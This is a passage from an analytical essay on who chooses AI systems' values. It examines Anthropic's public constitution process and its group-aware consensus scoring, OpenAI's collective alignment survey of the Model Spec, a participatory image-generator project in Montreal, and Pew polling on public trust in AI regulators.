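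Another option is to stop the regress at an institution people already accept. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that governments should bring AI rule-making into forums that a political community already treats as authoritative. He thinks a company can improve its procedures, as Meta did by setting up an Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions, without showing why the company should have so much power. Hampshire would probably have approved, since he thought people come to respect institutions through long use. However, a system used in a hundred countries has no such forum. Americans may accept what Congress decides about an assistant, but Nigerians who use the same assistant can't vote for members of Congress.

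### Who made the choices in practice

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, asked the public to help write rules for a chatbot. CIP had been running Alignment Assemblies, which test ways for the public to influence AI. Anthropic already trained its Claude models with constitutional AI, a method that steers a model's behaviour with a written list of principles. The method works with any list, so the two organisations could replace Anthropic's principles with the public's.

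Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) is based on input from about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. On Polis, an online platform for voting on short statements, they voted on rules the organisers had supplied and added 1,127 statements of their own, so they had some control over the questions. The organisers removed unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and rewrote the rest into a form they could use for training.

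Polis groups people by how they vote, and here it found two groups. The organisers chose principles by *group-aware consensus*, a score that multiplies together the share of each group that agrees, with a small correction for statements with few votes. The next table uses invented statements and shares to show how this differs from counting everyone together.

| | Larger group (750 people) | Smaller group (250 people) | Everyone | Group-aware score |
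|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 95% agree | 45% agree | 82.5% | 0.95 × 0.45 ≈ 0.43 |
| Statement Y | 75% agree | 75% agree | 75% | 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56 |

An ordinary count ranks statement X first, while the group-aware score ranks Y first. On X, changing one vote moves the group-aware score by 0.0038 if the voter is in the smaller group and by 0.0006 if the voter is in the larger one, so members of the smaller group have about six times the influence. The score is a sensible way to find common ground, but Waldron could hardly accept it, because his case for majority voting rests partly on equal influence. Someone who worries about groups that keep being outvoted might prefer it. The participants didn't vote on which rule to use.

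Some participants wanted the AI system to put the common good ahead of individual rights, and others wanted it to put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither statement had enough support in both groups, so the rule kept both out of the public constitution. The participants did agree on the remaining principles, but partly because the rule had removed the question that divided them. Users will still raise that question with a chatbot, and something else in its training will then determine the answer. This is close to what Steingrüber and Baum feared.

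Anthropic's post *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public's constitution and the company's own overlapped in about half of their ideas, and that the public's put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. In a paper of the same name, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did about as well at language and mathematics. These tests compare the models, so they don't measure whether people whose statements were rejected would accept the result. Anthropic also kept the power to decide what to do with the public's constitution. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

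OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began from its own rules, the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had been running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025), published by OpenAI that August, reports a survey that compared the views of more than 1,000 people worldwide with the Spec. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements.

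LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports 80 percent agreement among participants from more than 50 countries of origin. That averages at most about 20 people per country, too few to show what any one country thinks. The public can also be deeply divided even when the rate of agreement with a document is high. If people split 55 to 45 on every question, a document can match the majority view 80 percent of the time, while two people picked at random agree with each other only about half the time.

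OpenAI wrote the document, recruited the participants and decided what to do with their answers. According to Longterm Wiki, it turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of the company's mechanisms for public feedback, and says the company revises the spec as it learns from feedback and from how people use its models.

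A recent project in Montreal gave participants more control over the questions. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year process in which people from 30 community organisations helped train an image generator to produce more inclusive public spaces. They proposed 634 concepts and reduced them in workshops to six criteria, including accessibility, safety and comfort. They then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images.

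The training method needed a single winner from each pair, so the researchers combined the judgments by majority vote. If one picture of a public square is better on three criteria, worse on two and equal on the sixth, the model learns only that it is better. A wheelchair user who cares mostly about accessibility might disagree, even though she helped to choose the criteria. The people comparing images often gave neutral answers, which Mushkani points out might reflect disagreement or difficult trade-offs that a forced choice would hide.

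| | Public constitution (2023) | OpenAI's survey (2025) | Montreal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the participants | Anthropic and CIP | OpenAI | The researchers |
| Who wrote the questions | The organisers, with additions from participants | OpenAI | Participants chose the criteria |
| How the answers became a result | Group-aware consensus | Comparison with the Spec, then OpenAI's decision | Majority vote, to suit the training method |
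| Whether participants could change that | No | No | No |

In all three projects, the organisers decided how to combine people's views. Mushkani distinguishes a system that represents many views from a process in which the people affected can change the categories and the rules. By that standard, only the Montreal project did much more than represent many views. He also cites a distinction by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues between public input that only advises and processes that bind a developer or govern the process itself. Both company exercises were advisory.

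None of the three asked participants which procedure they thought was right, so none shows that people agree more about how to set an AI system's values than about the values themselves. The company exercises found agreement on fairly general statements about how a chatbot should behave. These statements express substantive values, and earlier surveys found that such agreement often weakens when the questions become specific.

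Organisers could at least test how much their own choices affect the result. OpenAI published its survey data, so anyone can combine the answers by several rules and see whether the conclusions change. If they don't, people who disagree about the best rule can still agree about the result. Dietrich's method relies on this kind of agreement. The same test wouldn't work for standing, meaning whose views count, because the data include only the people OpenAI chose to ask.

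### Whom the public trusts

Pollsters have mostly asked who should regulate AI or whom people trust to do so, not who should choose an AI system's values. A person might want her government to stop AI companies from releasing dangerous models but strongly object to it telling them what their models should say about abortion. Still, an agreed procedure would need an organiser whom people on different sides trust, and the polls give some idea of how hard it would be to find one.

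In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 55 percent of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, with 89 percent in India and 22 percent in Greece. Median trust was 53 percent for the European Union, 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so people elsewhere have less trust in the two governments best placed to impose a procedure on those companies than in the European Union or their own country.

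Forty-four percent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI, and 47 percent did not. Among Republicans, 54 percent trusted it, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. If everyone who didn't express trust counts as distrustful, a randomly chosen Republican and Democrat had a 0.49 chance of giving the same answer, about the same as if both had answered at random. Pew asked the question a few months after Trump returned to office. Trust in elections has tended to follow the party in power, so the gap may reflect who was president as much as views on who should regulate AI.
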